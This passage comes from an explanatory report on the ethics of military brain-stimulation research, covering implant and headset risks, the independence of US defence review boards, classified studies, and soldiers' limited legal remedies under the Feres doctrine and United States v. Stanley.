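| Infection (Bullard et al.) | 4.57% | about 1 |
| Bleeding (Bullard et al.) | 2.86% | 0.6 |
| Broken wire (Bullard et al.) | 2.56% | 0.5 |

Even at the lower rates, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 20 gets an infection and a 44% chance that at least one has a bleed. Some bleeds cause no symptoms, while others leave a person unable to speak or move an arm. Patients who receive deep brain stimulation are usually older than soldiers, so young volunteers might bleed less often. But soldiers parachute, wear helmets and stand near explosions, which probably makes damage to the implanted wires more likely.

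Twenty soldiers who wore the headset instead would need no surgery, so they would avoid the complications in the table. Some would probably feel tingling or itching, and there are a few reports of seizures and blackouts with commercial stimulators. Moreno and colleagues add possible effects on personality and memory, and dependence on the device. Researchers can't describe these risks well beforehand because learning about them is one aim of the research. Further risks arise as the software adapts.

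The headset is almost certainly much safer than the implant, but a small trial can't show how safe it is. If none of 20 wearers has a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and if none of the 60 soldiers who wear a working headset in the full trial has one, it could still be as high as 5%. The board therefore needs records from the far larger number of people who have had similar stimulation elsewhere.

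The most predictable harm in the headset trial comes from the short nights, and it also affects the soldiers with the sham headset. The board should ask whether the researchers need all ten nights. It should also make sure that nobody drives or handles a weapon until they have slept.

Moreno and colleagues warn that military research can also attract hostile parties, a danger that a civilian sleep study would rarely pose. They compare enhanced soldiers to newly developed weapons, which an enemy might want to study or disable, and argue that the soldiers' countries must protect them accordingly.

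### Does the military need the device?

In medicine, a procedure is necessary if no other would achieve the same result at lower cost. Moreno and colleagues want researchers to meet the same standard for military goals. They argue that it is unethical to expose people to risk for a device the military doesn't need, however well it might work. They want researchers to establish whether a device is necessary before considering its risk, and see no reason to reject implants until then.

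The headset is meant to help soldiers on night watch miss nothing. The Army can also pursue that goal with naps, shorter shifts, coffee, modafinil or more guards. A trial that compares the headset only with a sham can't show that the Army needs it, because the headset might beat the sham and still do no better than coffee. The researchers could add a third group that gets caffeine. But with 40 soldiers in each group instead of 60, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would rise from about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, and the headset's advantage over coffee is probably smaller than its advantage over a sham. A proper test of necessity would therefore need more volunteers, and the board would have to accept more people losing sleep to find out whether the Army needs the headset.

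Moreno and colleagues criticize RAND by the same standard. In 2020 RAND published a study that asked military and technical specialists which of seven capabilities of military brain-computer interfaces, such as controlling weapons or managing communications, would be more useful in urban fighting when clearing a building of insurgents or evacuating the wounded. The specialists did not compare the interfaces with existing equipment. A thought-controlled radio may be useful, but if an ordinary radio does the job, there is no reason to put electrodes in anyone's brain to test a thought-controlled one.

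Moreno and colleagues also object that RAND focused on too narrow a kind of war. Counterinsurgency now includes drones, cyber operations and winning over civilians, and Western armies may have to fight China or Russia instead. To deal with civilians, soldiers need languages, cultural knowledge and skill in managing conflict. Moreno and colleagues think wearable devices that speed up learning would help more than implants, whose military role they call unsubstantiated and perhaps marginal.

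The criticism is right about trials on people but a little harsh on RAND, which was making an initial assessment of a technology that hardly existed. Asking what might be useful is a sensible start, but it becomes a problem if a sponsor presents the answers to a review board as proof of need. Moreno and colleagues also fall short of their own standard. They write that wearable interfaces and nerve stimulation help operators organise information and identify threats quickly, but the source they cite, *DARPA investment in peripheral nerve interfaces for prosthetics, prescriptions, and plasticity* (2020), is a commentary on design considerations, not a controlled trial or a comparison with ordinary training.

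A necessity test can also be used against the people it should protect. The Army's 1959 staff study on LSD cited the stakes in intelligence work to argue for looser ethical standards. Boards should therefore treat necessity as an extra condition a study must meet, never as a reason to accept higher risk.

### Some yes, most no

Two of Moreno's co-authors are more sceptical. In *Can We Justify Military Enhancements? Some Yes, Most No*, Hereth and Evans (2022) conclude that some enhancements can be justified but most cannot. They note that the US defence department has intended to enhance its personnel for at least 20 years, and that falling recruitment, an ageing force and new strategic challenges have made this more urgent. Falling recruitment is a weak argument for a risky trial, since a government can also raise pay to attract recruits.

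*How Do We Justify Research into Enhanced Warfighters?* (Hereth, Evans and colleagues, 2024) offers three possible justifications that a review board could use under the Common Rule. The research might reduce risk to soldiers and their units, protect third parties such as civilians, or make the military more effective.

Risk reduction is the military benefit that best fits a board's usual work, because the board can weigh harm to some soldiers against harm to others. An alert sentry is less likely to die, and so are the people asleep behind the sentry. But the 120 volunteers are in a laboratory, so they gain only if the device works and the Army later issues it to them.

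Protecting civilians is a strong reason in principle, because exhausted people with weapons make terrible mistakes. But a headset that reduces lapses of attention doesn't necessarily improve decisions about whom to shoot, so researchers who rely on this reason should test those decisions too. Military effectiveness is the broadest of the three reasons and the easiest to abuse, because almost anything an army wants to buy would make it more effective. A board should ask for evidence of necessity before giving this reason much weight.

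### Treating injured troops first

Another proposal in the bioethics literature is to begin with people who need the technology. Under this proposal, US Special Operations Command, which organises and equips the country's elite forces, would support trials of medical brain-computer interfaces for its injured members instead of waiting for enhancement devices to mature. Many of these troops have brain injuries from blasts, spinal injuries from parachute landings, or amputations. Many want to keep serving, and 58% of amputees from the Army's Special Forces have stayed in the military. In 2023 a team used two implants to reconnect a paralysed man's brain and spinal cord, and he could stand, walk and climb stairs.

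A soldier who cannot walk may weigh the rates in the table differently from a healthy volunteer. A 3% chance of a bleed may be worth taking for the chance to walk, and the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit. Treating these patients first would also show how implants behave in soldiers' bodies over several years, before anybody considers putting one in a healthy soldier.

The proposal has drawbacks of its own. An injured soldier who has tried everything else may see the trial as a last hope and discount its dangers, which healthy volunteers rarely have reason to do. Taking part can mean three four-hour sessions a week, or 480 hours over a 40-week year. Losing an implant that works can also harm a patient. One woman with severe epilepsy had an implant that warned her of seizures, and lost it when the company ran out of money. She described switching it off as the start of a period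 of mourning. Good results in patients would not justify implants in healthy soldiers, because healthy soldiers would not get the medical benefit that offsets the risks of surgery.

### A limit that consent cannot lift

The Common Rule sets no fixed ceiling on the risk that a competent adult may accept. The Nuremberg Code comes closer to one, since it forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone.

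The case against a stricter ceiling is that soldiers already risk their lives on purpose, and that other healthy people, such as living kidney donors, undergo surgery for someone else's sake. If a soldier may die holding a bridge, it seems odd to forbid the same soldier to accept a 3% risk of a bleed for an implant that might one day save a battalion. But a commander knows roughly how much the bridge matters that day, and a kidney donor knows who will get the kidney, while no trial has yet shown the benefit for which the implant volunteer would accept surgery. Surgeons also turn away willing donors when the operation would be too dangerous for them.

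A ceiling on risk is also useful because a board can judge risk much better than it can judge whether a private felt free to refuse. If some soldiers consent less freely than it appears, the ceiling limits the risk they face. The drawback is that it keeps sincere volunteers out of the most dangerous studies.

The limit should apply to lasting harm rather than to all complications, because a displaced wire usually means another small operation, whereas a bleed can cause permanent disability. For research that aims only to improve performance, the limit should at present rule out opening a healthy person's skull. DARPA's preference for non-surgical devices supports this limit. A 44% chance that at least one of 20 healthy volunteers will bleed, for an unproven benefit, is a fairly convincing argument against implants, although Moreno and colleagues complain that people who reject them seldom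 offer convincing arguments.

The answer could change as surgery improves. If long experience with patients reduced the rate of bleeding to one in 1,000, the chance of bleeding in at least one of 20 volunteers would fall to about 2%. A country facing defeat might want to lift the limit sooner. In that case, its legislature should do so openly and for a fixed period, because a soldier's consent does not show that the war depends on the experiment.

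## How independent are the people who review the research?

A limit on risk protects soldiers only if a review board will enforce it against an institution that wants the device. That depends partly on who appoints the board's members, who pays its staff and who can overrule it. For the headset study, the answers vary with who runs the trial. If a university runs it on an Army grant, the university's board does the main review and a defence department official checks the result. If an Army laboratory runs it, one of the department's boards normally does the review.

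### The board and the official who appoints it

A defence institution that conducts research on people has an institutional official, usually its most senior person, who is accountable for that research. The Defense Health Agency's *Protecting Human Subjects in Research* (2023), which covers military hospitals and clinics, gives this official wide control over the review board. The official appoints every member in writing, including the chair, and provides the board's staff, training and meeting space. The institution's own research protection director nominates the members, who may be active-duty personnel, civilian government employees or people from the community.

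The official may block a study that the board approved but may not approve one that the board rejected. The Department of the Air Force applies the same principle to the reviewers above the board, who can't use a second review to approve a study that the board rejected. This rule is probably the best formal protection in the system, because nobody above the board can simply overrule its refusal.

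A determined sponsor might still look for another board. Before the Gulf War, a second military board approved giving botulinum vaccine to troops without consent after the first had recommended asking for it. The ban on overruling applies to officials and higher reviewers, but it doesn't by itself stop a different board from reviewing the same study. Another rule makes it harder to create a friendlier board. A service or agency must justify any new or substantially changed board in writing at least 120 business days ahead, and the department's human research protection office must agree. Closing a board requires only the same notice.

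Officials can also influence a board without overruling it. A captain on the board may worry about promotion, and a civilian employee may worry about a supervisor's reaction. An institutional official who is tired of refusals can appoint other people next time. How often this happens is unknown, and a member who gave way would have little reason to report it.

Air Force rules bar institutional officials from sitting on their own boards and programme managers from reviewing studies they manage. The rules also count command influence as a conflict of interest. Reviewers must have access to the institutional official to raise concerns about undue influence, although they may have to talk to the official's deputy first. But the person who hears the complaint may be the one exerting the influence. The Defense Health Agency reduces this problem by also requiring reports of coercion or undue influence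 to go to its central research protection office.

The problem is sharper at military academies. The United States Military Academy's *USMA Regulation 70-25* makes the Superintendent, the general who runs West Point, the academy's institutional official for research on people. If researchers brought the headset trial to West Point, the officer who commands the cadets would also be the official responsible for protecting them as research subjects.

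### The offices above the board

The table shows who chooses each reviewer and what each can do.

| Reviewer | Chosen by | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Department's own review board | The institutional official | Approve, refuse or suspend a study |
| University review board | The university | Approve, refuse or suspend a study |
| Human research protection official, who checks university studies | In the Defense Health Agency, the institutional official | Accept or reject a university board's approval |
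| Component office, which oversees research in one service or agency | The service or agency | Audit institutions and suspend or revoke their permission to do research |
| Department's human research protection office | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Halt studies, limit a component's powers and give final approval to classified studies |

The Defense Department's purchasing rules, in DFARS's *Human research* (2025), make the part of the department that sponsors a study responsible for overseeing it and require that part to have a human research protection official. The sponsor may therefore want the result, pay for the work and check that the researchers followed the rules. In the Defense Health Agency, contractors are allowed to prepare the official's review but not to make the decision.

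Military components differ in who is responsible for protecting research subjects. The Air Force gives this responsibility to the Surgeon General, its senior doctor. The Defense Health Agency gives it to the deputy assistant director for research and engineering, who also manages the research. The Air Force's arrangement is better because its official is primarily a doctor.

The same combination exists at the top of the department. Under the Air Force's reprint of Instruction 3216.02, which includes the June 2022 change, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has authority over the protection office, may grant exceptions to the instruction, and exercises the Secretary of Defense's powers under section 980, the law on consent in defence-funded research. According to Michigan State University's guide, which follows the July 2025 change, the protection office or its delegate can waive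 consent under section 980. Congress gave that power to the Secretary, and it has moved down two levels to the office that is supposed to protect participants.

The Under Secretary is also the department's chief technology officer, and DARPA, which ran the N3 and TNT programmes, reports to that office. The instruction places the director of the Human Systems Directorate between the Under Secretary and the head of the protection office. The director's field includes human performance and how people work with machines. If the protection office wanted to halt the headset study, its head might have to explain this to a superior whose job includes improving soldiers' performance.

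Exceptions must be consistent with law, and the senior official of the service or agency must justify them in writing. But the ban on captains at recruitment sessions and the duty to appoint an ombudsperson come from the instruction, not from a statute, so the Under Secretary could lift them for a particular study. The Under Secretary also holds the powers that the Common Rule gives to the head of a department, including the power to decide finally whether the rule covers an activity and to waive parts of it for specific research, normally with public notice. Both kinds of decision must respect the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement on which American research ethics rests.

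An office close to the person who controls research money can get researchers to obey it, which a distant watchdog might not be able to do. The Under Secretary can halt a study, and the protection office can inspect institutions without notice. But these powers work best against a careless laboratory and worst against a programme that the Under Secretary wants.

Congress feared that people who develop weapons would judge them too favorably, so it protected the independence of the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees weapons testing. The director is a presidential appointee whom the Senate confirms, can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission, and must report to Congress every year. The same concern applies to people who develop cognitive enhancement headsets, but the head of the protection office has no comparable independence.

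### The lost research monitor

A board's power to suspend a study is useful only if someone tells the board that the study has gone wrong. For studies above minimal risk, the 2011 instruction required an independent monitor to do this, unless the head of the component waived the rule. The monitor could also watch recruitment and consent, question participants, consult people outside the study, remove a participant, or stop the study.

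The 2020 version dropped the requirement for a monitor. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, tells its researchers that studies approved with a monitor must follow the monitoring plan unless the board receives a request to change it.

The old rule required a monitor for a study slightly above minimal risk as well as for one that put soldiers under anesthesia for surgery. A monitor supplied by the institution could become a formality. Letting a board decide that a simple study doesn't need a monitor is reasonable, but the department removed the requirement even for the riskiest studies, where it could have kept it.

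The difference would show on the eighth night of the headset trial. Suppose the software is stimulating one soldier far more often than expected, and he is irritable and confused but says he wants to carry on. The board can suspend the study, but its members are at home. The protection office can halt it, but doesn't know there is a problem. The researchers in the room can stop, but they would lose data from a trial they may have spent years preparing. The monitor was the only person with both the authority to act that night and no stake in the result.

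### Classified studies

The department might classify the headset trial to keep an enemy from learning how to confuse the device, but a review board would still have to approve the trial. The Air Force requires its institutions to use reviewers with the right clearance. The component must then review the study, and the department's protection office gives final approval.

These rules are weaker than those in the memorandum on classified research with people that President Clinton signed on 27 March 1997, after the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had reported. The memorandum ruled out waivers of consent and required researchers to tell participants that the project was classified. Review boards had to include a member from outside the government, with any necessary clearance. A member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the President's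 science adviser. Agencies were to report how many classified studies they ran and how many people took part, so that the totals could become public.

Clinton told the agencies to write these protections into the Common Rule, but the rule still has no section on classified research. The defence department put many of them into its 2011 instruction, which also required the Secretary of Defense to approve each classified study that needed full review. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* still lists several, including review by a full meeting of the board, a voting member who is not a federal employee, and appeal to the Secretary of Defense. Those three are missing from the instruction as amended in June 2022, so a researcher relying on the university's manual would expect protections the department no longer promises.

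The appeal mattered because it gave a dissenting member a lawful way to reach someone who could stop a secret study. A member who is outvoted on an ordinary study can resign and explain why in public, but a member who described a classified study would risk prosecution.

Outsiders can see very little. The Under Secretary must keep a list of classified studies, but the department does not publish it. Even for unclassified trials, the component's protection office decides what to black out when researchers post a consent form online. Universities could provide an outside view, but many refuse classified work, and Michigan State University accepts none. The most secret studies are therefore likely to get the least independent review.

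### How well does review work?

The department has many internal checks. The Under Secretary's office assesses the protection programme of each service and agency every two years. The Air Force reviews its institutions' plans, normally every three years, and its assessors may sit in on a board meeting. The Air Force also audits samples of reviewers' decisions, usually remotely and with at least 20 business days' notice. Institutions must check a representative sample of their own studies at least once a year. These checks should include visits to research sites, with the checkers watching researchers seek consent where appropriate.

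Most of this auditing checks whether the staff did their jobs. The Air Force suggests interviewing investigators and research staff, not the volunteers. An auditor could find every form in order without learning that a sergeant had told the platoon to sign. GAO's 1984 review of Army consent documents had the same limit.

The results of these reviews also stay largely inside the department. Components must report suspended studies and proven cases of serious noncompliance to the protection office within five business days, but there is no public tally of these reports or of how often the department's boards refuse a proposal. The office's page, the Department of Defense's *Directorate of Human Research Protections*, sets out an aim of "exemplary programs, constantly focused on the welfare of participants". Outsiders cannot judge how close the programmes come to that aim without figures on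 refusals, suspensions and complaints.

In 2008 Timothy Kuklo, a former surgeon at Walter Reed, the Army's leading hospital, published a study reporting that a bone-growth product had helped soldiers with badly broken legs. This well-known failure of oversight came to light through a complaint rather than an audit, when one of the named co-authors said he had not taken part. An Army inquiry found that Kuklo had forged the signatures of four colleagues and published without the Army's approval, and the journal withdrew the article in 2009. The case shows that a researcher who avoids the review system can publish in an outside journal before the system notices, though it is weak evidence on whether boards give way to commanders.

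Civilian boards get little inspection either. In January 2023 GAO reported that the United States had about 2,300 review boards. The health department office that oversees many of them carried out only three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged about 133. A university board may be more independent of the chain of command than a military one, but it is not necessarily better.

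The largest documented staffing change affects oversight of equipment that never reaches a review board. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The department said the office duplicated other work. If the Army tested the headset as equipment, the reduced office would be one of the few independent bodies that might look at the test.

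It is not publicly known how much the department's wider job cuts in 2025 and 2026 affected the research protection offices. The Defense Health Agency's central office has no say over staffing at the institutions it oversees, so if a hospital leaves its research protection posts empty, the office can withdraw the hospital's permission to do research but can't make it hire anyone.

### Other countries

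In Britain, the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee must give a favourable opinion before any research on people that the ministry runs, funds or sponsors can begin, whether the researchers are soldiers, officials or contractors. A separate committee first checks the science. Because all this research goes to the same ethics committee, a base commander can't appoint the board that reviews a study of the base's own troops, and a sponsor can't take a study to a different military board. The committee has independent and lay members, but it belongs to the ministry. Its secretariat has been based at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has its main site at Porton Down and is one of the ministry's largest users of research volunteers.

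Israel's army also has its own review board, within its Medical Corps, and many papers by Israeli military doctors cite the board's approval. After the dispute over the Omer-2 vaccine trial, the obvious reform would have been to give people outside the army more say over such studies. Little public evidence shows whether that happened, so it is hard to tell how a trial like Omer-2 would fare today.

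Australia offers a clearer model. Its departments of defence and veterans' affairs share a human research ethics committee, which works under the same National Statement as civilian committees. At least a third of a committee's members should come from outside the institution, and the committee must include a lawyer and people with no scientific or medical background. The National Statement also lists members of the defence forces among the people whose unequal relationships with superiors may affect their consent. The committee is still internal, but a civilian health research body sets the standard, and the defence department can't amend it.

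China's civilian rules, the 2023 measures on science and technology ethics, require institutions in sensitive fields to set up review committees with outside members. Projects on a special list need a further expert review, and the list includes human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A closed-loop headset might well qualify. Chinese military medical universities also cite ethics approval in published studies of sleep-deprived volunteers, so some review exists. There is no documentation of who sits on those committees, whether they have ever refused a military sponsor, or whether unpublished studies go to them at all.

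### Is internal review good enough?

The strongest of the four main arguments for internal review is about expertise. A board of university doctors might not know that a soldier who fails a neurological test can lose their job, or that "voluntary" training is often not voluntary. Officers and sergeants know this from experience, and a board without them would miss dangers. But a board can get this knowledge without letting the institution control its membership. The Defense Health Agency already tells boards to consult outside experts, and the Air Force lets medical professionals advise a board without voting. Military experts could advise a civilian board in the same way.

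Secrecy is a weaker argument. Some studies need reviewers with security clearances, but civilians can hold clearances, and the 1997 memorandum assumed that they would. Many military studies also aren't secret, including the headset trial as described here.

Internal boards have an obvious advantage in speed because their members know the forms and the bases. The Air Force tells reviewers to minimize research delay as well as to ensure that studies comply with the rules. Without figures comparing military and civilian boards, it is difficult to say how much time an outside review would add. A few extra weeks would matter in an outbreak of disease among deployed troops, but much less for a headset that the Army might issue several years later. Emergency studies could have their own faster procedure.

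Civilian boards already review much of the department's research, because universities and companies do the work, and this is a substantial protection. The department's official can reject a university board's approval or demand changes, but can't force the board to approve. Still, a university that depends on grants has a reason to keep the sponsor happy. When a study runs at several American sites, the Common Rule usually requires a single board to review the whole project, and the department supporting the study either names that board or decides whether to accept the one the lead institution proposes.

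The option of using civilian boards also weakens the case for internal ones. Under the instruction, a defence institution can already rely on an outside partner's board for their joint studies, provided the board is registered and agrees in writing to apply the department's rules, and the institution checks the protocol against its own requirements. An Army laboratory that ran the headset trial with a university could therefore choose to give the main review to people whose promotions don't depend on the Army, rather than keep it in-house.

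## What happens to participants who are harmed?

Even a well-reviewed trial can injure someone. A soldier who agrees to wear the headset accepts a small chance of a seizure, along with whatever rules determine who treats the soldier, who pays if the seizure ends a career, and whether anyone has to answer for a mistake. Civilian volunteers injured by careless researchers can usually sue, but American service members usually can't sue their government, and a 19-year-old private is unlikely to know that. The Common Rule requires researchers to explain what treatment or compensation is available, but doesn't require them to mention the bar on lawsuits.

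### The Feres doctrine

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government when its employees injure them through negligence. Congress excluded claims arising from combat in wartime, which suggests it meant to allow soldiers' other claims. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), however, the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable for injuries to service members that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". The ruling covered three claims, one over a death in a barracks fire and two alleging negligence by Army surgeons.

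By 1987 the Court had settled on three reasons for the rule. The relationship between soldiers and the government is a federal matter, so it shouldn't depend on the injury law of each state. Soldiers already receive disability and death benefits. And lawsuits would draw judges into military decisions and weaken discipline.

The argument about benefits is strong in research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021) describes a compensation system that covers almost any death or disability incurred in service, whatever the cause. A soldier disabled by the headset could therefore receive treatment and disability pay without proving that anyone was careless. American civilians who volunteer for research have no general right to either. But the soldier has to connect the illness to the study, which was hard for the Edgewood volunteers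 because their medical records didn't mention the tests.

The argument about discipline applies poorly to a research trial. The recruitment rules keep the captain out of the room so that joining is the soldier's own decision. A soldier who sued over the strength of the current would be challenging a researcher's judgement, not an order, but that wouldn't help. The courts ask only whether the injury was incident to service, which they read broadly. In 2021 a distracted government driver killed Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck as he rode his motorcycle home for lunch, off duty but on base, and the courts rejected his widow's claim. A soldier who spent ten duty nights in an Army trial would have a much weaker case than hers.

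### *United States v. Stanley*

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Stanley* (1987) applied this rule to a secret experiment. In February 1958 James Stanley, a master sergeant at Fort Knox, volunteered to test clothing and equipment designed to protect against chemical weapons. Researchers at the Army's laboratories in Maryland secretly gave him LSD four times that month. According to his complaint, which the Court accepted as true for its ruling, he then had hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it later. The Army discharged him in 1969, and his marriage ended a year later. In December 1975 the Army wrote to ask for his help with a study of LSD's long-term effects on "volunteers who participated". He learned from this letter that he had been given the drug.

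Stanley first sued the government for negligence. The lower courts dismissed the claim under Feres because he had been on active duty in a genuine Army programme. He then argued that the Army had committed a separate wrong by failing to warn, monitor or treat him after 1969, when he was a civilian. A district judge rejected this too, ruling that the later neglect was not distinct from what happened before his discharge. His remaining claim was against individual officials for violating his constitutional rights. Since *Bivens* (1971), federal courts had sometimes allowed such claims, but not when "special factors" made a judge hesitate.

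The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Stanley could not bring that claim either. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress, not judges, the power to make rules for the armed forces. Stanley had pointed out that the officials were probably not his superiors, so his suit would not set a soldier against a commander. Scalia replied that even finding out whether a suit threatened discipline would mean questioning officers under oath about their commands, and that a simple test would avoid this. He thought it irrelevant whether Stanley had any other adequate remedy. He also admitted that where to draw the line was "essentially a policy judgment".

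Justice William Brennan's dissent began with the Nuremberg Code. He argued that federal officials who knowingly violate clear constitutional rights normally have to pay damages. Concern for military obedience could not justify an exception here, he wrote, because a man who doesn't know he is being drugged has no order to obey. A court order to stop an experiment comes too late for someone already injured.

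Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted the general bar on soldiers' suits but thought this experiment was "so far beyond the bounds of human decency" that it could not be part of the military mission. Her narrow exception would have helped Stanley, whom researchers deceived, but not a soldier who agreed to wear the headset and had a seizure because someone set it carelessly. She wrote that no amount of negligence or recklessness would justify a soldier's suit.

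Brennan's position is more convincing for research. The majority's worry about officers testifying is reasonable for decisions in the field, but an experiment has a written protocol, a review board and a consent form, so a judge could assess it much as in a civilian case. Seven weeks before the ruling, a federal judge in New York had ordered the government to pay about $700,000 over the death of Harold Blauer, a civilian patient who died in Army-funded research in 1953. Stanley got nothing from the courts. Congress passed a private law for him in 1994, and arbitrators later awarded him about $400,000, but few injured soldiers can expect Congress to pass a law for them.

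### Attempts to change the rule

The Supreme Court has recently refused to reconsider Feres, though several justices dislike it. In February 2025 it declined to hear *Carter v. United States*, about a staff sergeant left paralysed by surgery at Walter Reed. Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), who had dissented as an appeals judge in the Gulf War drugs case, wrote that the Court had never given a coherent justification for the doctrine. In November the Court also declined to hear *Beck v. United States*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2025) called Feres "a difficult decision to justify" but voted to leave it alone because Congress can change the law and has repeatedly chosen not to.

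Congress has so far made exceptions for particular kinds of harm. A Senate bill of June 2026 would let troops file claims over sexual assault and harassment, according to Kime's *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault* (2026). It had not become law by 19 November, and Mohamed's *Congress, you can declare that sexual assault has no place in the military* (2026) urged Congress to act before the session ended. The bill would not help research volunteers.

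Private companies are easier to sue. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Winston Hencely, a former soldier who suffered severe brain injuries in a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, could sue a private contractor (Lucas, 2026, *Not the Usual 6-3*). A soldier might therefore have a claim against the headset's maker, or against a private university that ran the trial. However, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects manufacturers against claims of faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this applies to an adaptive headset. The maker would argue that the Army approved the method of adapting, and the soldier would argue that nobody approved the setting that caused the seizure.

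### The malpractice route

The largest exception dates from December 2019, when Congress let service members claim compensation for malpractice by military health care providers. They file a claim with the service that treated them instead of suing. The service decides the claim, and most claimants can appeal to a board run by the Defense Health Agency. The Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) confirms that no court can review the result.

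By May 2026, the services had received 764 medical malpractice claims, approved 73, and paid about $15 million of the $400 million Congress set aside, according to *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims since 2020* (Nieberg, 2026). The percentage in the title is somewhat low because it counts 293 claims that were still under review. The services approved about 15% of the 471 claims they had decided, the same share as in the 2024 fiscal year. The most common reason for denial that year was a deficient filing, such as one without an expert's report, which claimants may have to pay for themselves.

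The definition of a payable claim doesn't mention research, so an injured volunteer would have to meet the ordinary conditions. The provider must work for the defence department, and the mistake must have happened in one of its hospitals, larger clinics or fixed dental clinics. That excludes university researchers, as well as a laboratory or barracks where soldiers spend ten nights. The Code of Federal Regulations also rules out claims based on informed consent, defective products, intentional wrongs and breaches of medical confidentiality. These exclusions cover most of what could go wrong in the headset trial, including a misleading consent form, a faulty stimulator and a leak of someone's recordings to the captain.

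The route could still help some volunteers. If a soldier had a seizure during the trial and an Army hospital negligently sent them home untreated, the claim would probably qualify. A claim would probably also qualify if an Army surgeon botched an implant operation in an Army hospital, but not if a wire moved despite good surgery. Stanley's claim would still fail because it concerned deception in a laboratory.

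### The duty to warn and treat former subjects

Other veterans had more success with Stanley's argument about neglect after discharge. In 2009 Vietnam Veterans of America and several former test subjects sued the Army and the CIA. They asked for information and medical care instead of damages, which avoided the obstacle that had defeated Stanley. The Supreme Court had distinguished between paying soldiers for a past violation and ordering officials to stop an ongoing one.

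In *Vietnam Veterans of America v. CIA* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the Army's own regulation on research volunteers created duties that judges could enforce. The Army must give former subjects new information that may affect their well-being, even decades after the tests, and provide medical care for injuries the research caused. The trial judge had refused to order care because the veterans could go to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the appeals court held that this did not release the Army from its duty.

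This is the strongest protection that former American test subjects have won in court, but the duties come from an Army regulation, so they don't bind the Air Force, and the Army could rewrite them. A duty to pass on new information also achieves little if nobody looks for any. If wearers of brain stimulators began to develop epilepsy ten years later, the Army could warn the 120 soldiers only if someone had kept their addresses and studied what happened to them.

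### Care for research injuries

Instruction 3216.02 provides only limited care for people injured by research. The care is "space-available", meaning that a military hospital treats them if it has room after seeing those with a prior right to treatment. Under the Department of Defense rules for such care, officials should open it to people with no legal entitlement "very sparingly", and normally at a charge. Research volunteers appear to be exempt from the charge, but free care seems to be assured only while they are in the study, with anything longer requiring an official's approval. The duty to provide free care also seems to cover only studies that the department runs itself.

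Soldiers harmed in a trial are entitled to military care while they serve, but there is a gap once they leave. A soldier who develops seizures two years after discharge would have to rely on the Department of Veterans Affairs and show that the illness came from the trial. If a university ran the study, the Common Rule would require it only to state what care it offers, which could be none. The Declaration of Helsinki goes further and requires researchers to ensure appropriate treatment and compensation for people harmed by a study. The consent form for the headset trial should at least state when free care ends and who pays after that.

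### Devices that outlast the study

Unlike a drug or a headset, an implant stays in the body. It needs new batteries, software updates and a doctor with the right equipment to adjust it. If a wire breaks or the skin becomes infected, someone has to operate. The maker may also stop supporting it during the patient's lifetime. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its Argus II implant, which gave some blind people limited vision. More than 350 people had received one, and they could no longer count on a repair when a part failed.

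Discharge would also interrupt care for a soldier with an enhancement implant. Veterans' care is designed for illness and injury, and a working implant in a healthy person is neither. The Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors to arrange continued access after a trial for participants who still need a treatment that proved beneficial, but a healthy veteran doesn't need better attention in that sense. The Army might also demand the return of a sensitive device that the veteran wants to keep, or refuse to explain a classified one to the civilian surgeon who has to remove it.

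No general US rule requires a sponsor to maintain a device after a trial. Before the first implant operation, the sponsor should therefore set aside money for maintenance and removal, and deposit the designs and software with someone who could take over if the manufacturer failed. Veterans should be able to have the implant removed at any time, at the sponsor's expense. Whether the military may insist on removal is a harder question, but forcing surgery on a civilian would be indefensible, so a service shouldn't implant a device if it can't accept a veteran keeping it.

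### Britain's settlement and the Roche case

Britain used to have its own version of the Feres doctrine. Under the Crown Proceedings Act of 1947, service members could not sue over an injury if the government certified that it was attributable to service for the purposes of a pension. In 1987 Parliament lifted the bar for later injuries but allowed ministers to restore it in an emergency. British forces have since kept operating while facing negligence suits from their own members, which is some evidence against the American claim that such suits would destroy discipline.

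In January 2008 the Ministry of Defence agreed to pay £3 million to 360 Porton Down volunteers, about £8,300 each. A minister apologised in Parliament, though the ministry did not admit liability. The settlement meant that elderly men did not have to prove that a test in the 1950s had caused an illness in old age, but equal shares were poor compensation for anyone the tests had seriously harmed.

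Thomas Roche, who took part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests at Porton Down in the early 1960s, took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. Moulin lists his case among the court's cases on hazardous experiments. In October 2005 the judges held, by nine votes to eight, that the old bar on suing did not violate his right to a court. They held unanimously that Britain had violated his right to respect for private life by giving him no effective and accessible way to obtain records that would let him assess the risk he had run. The court awarded him €8,000 in damages.

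The ruling on records would matter a great deal for neurotechnology, because a soldier who wanted to link a later illness to the headset would need to know when it delivered current and how strongly. Deleting soldiers' recordings and personal models when they leave is the best way to protect their privacy, but it could destroy that evidence. Researchers can avoid this conflict by keeping the stimulation record separate from the EEG. They could then delete the EEG on the agreed date, put the stimulation record in the soldier's permanent medical file, and give the soldier a copy.

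## Which standards have been proposed, and what would they prevent?

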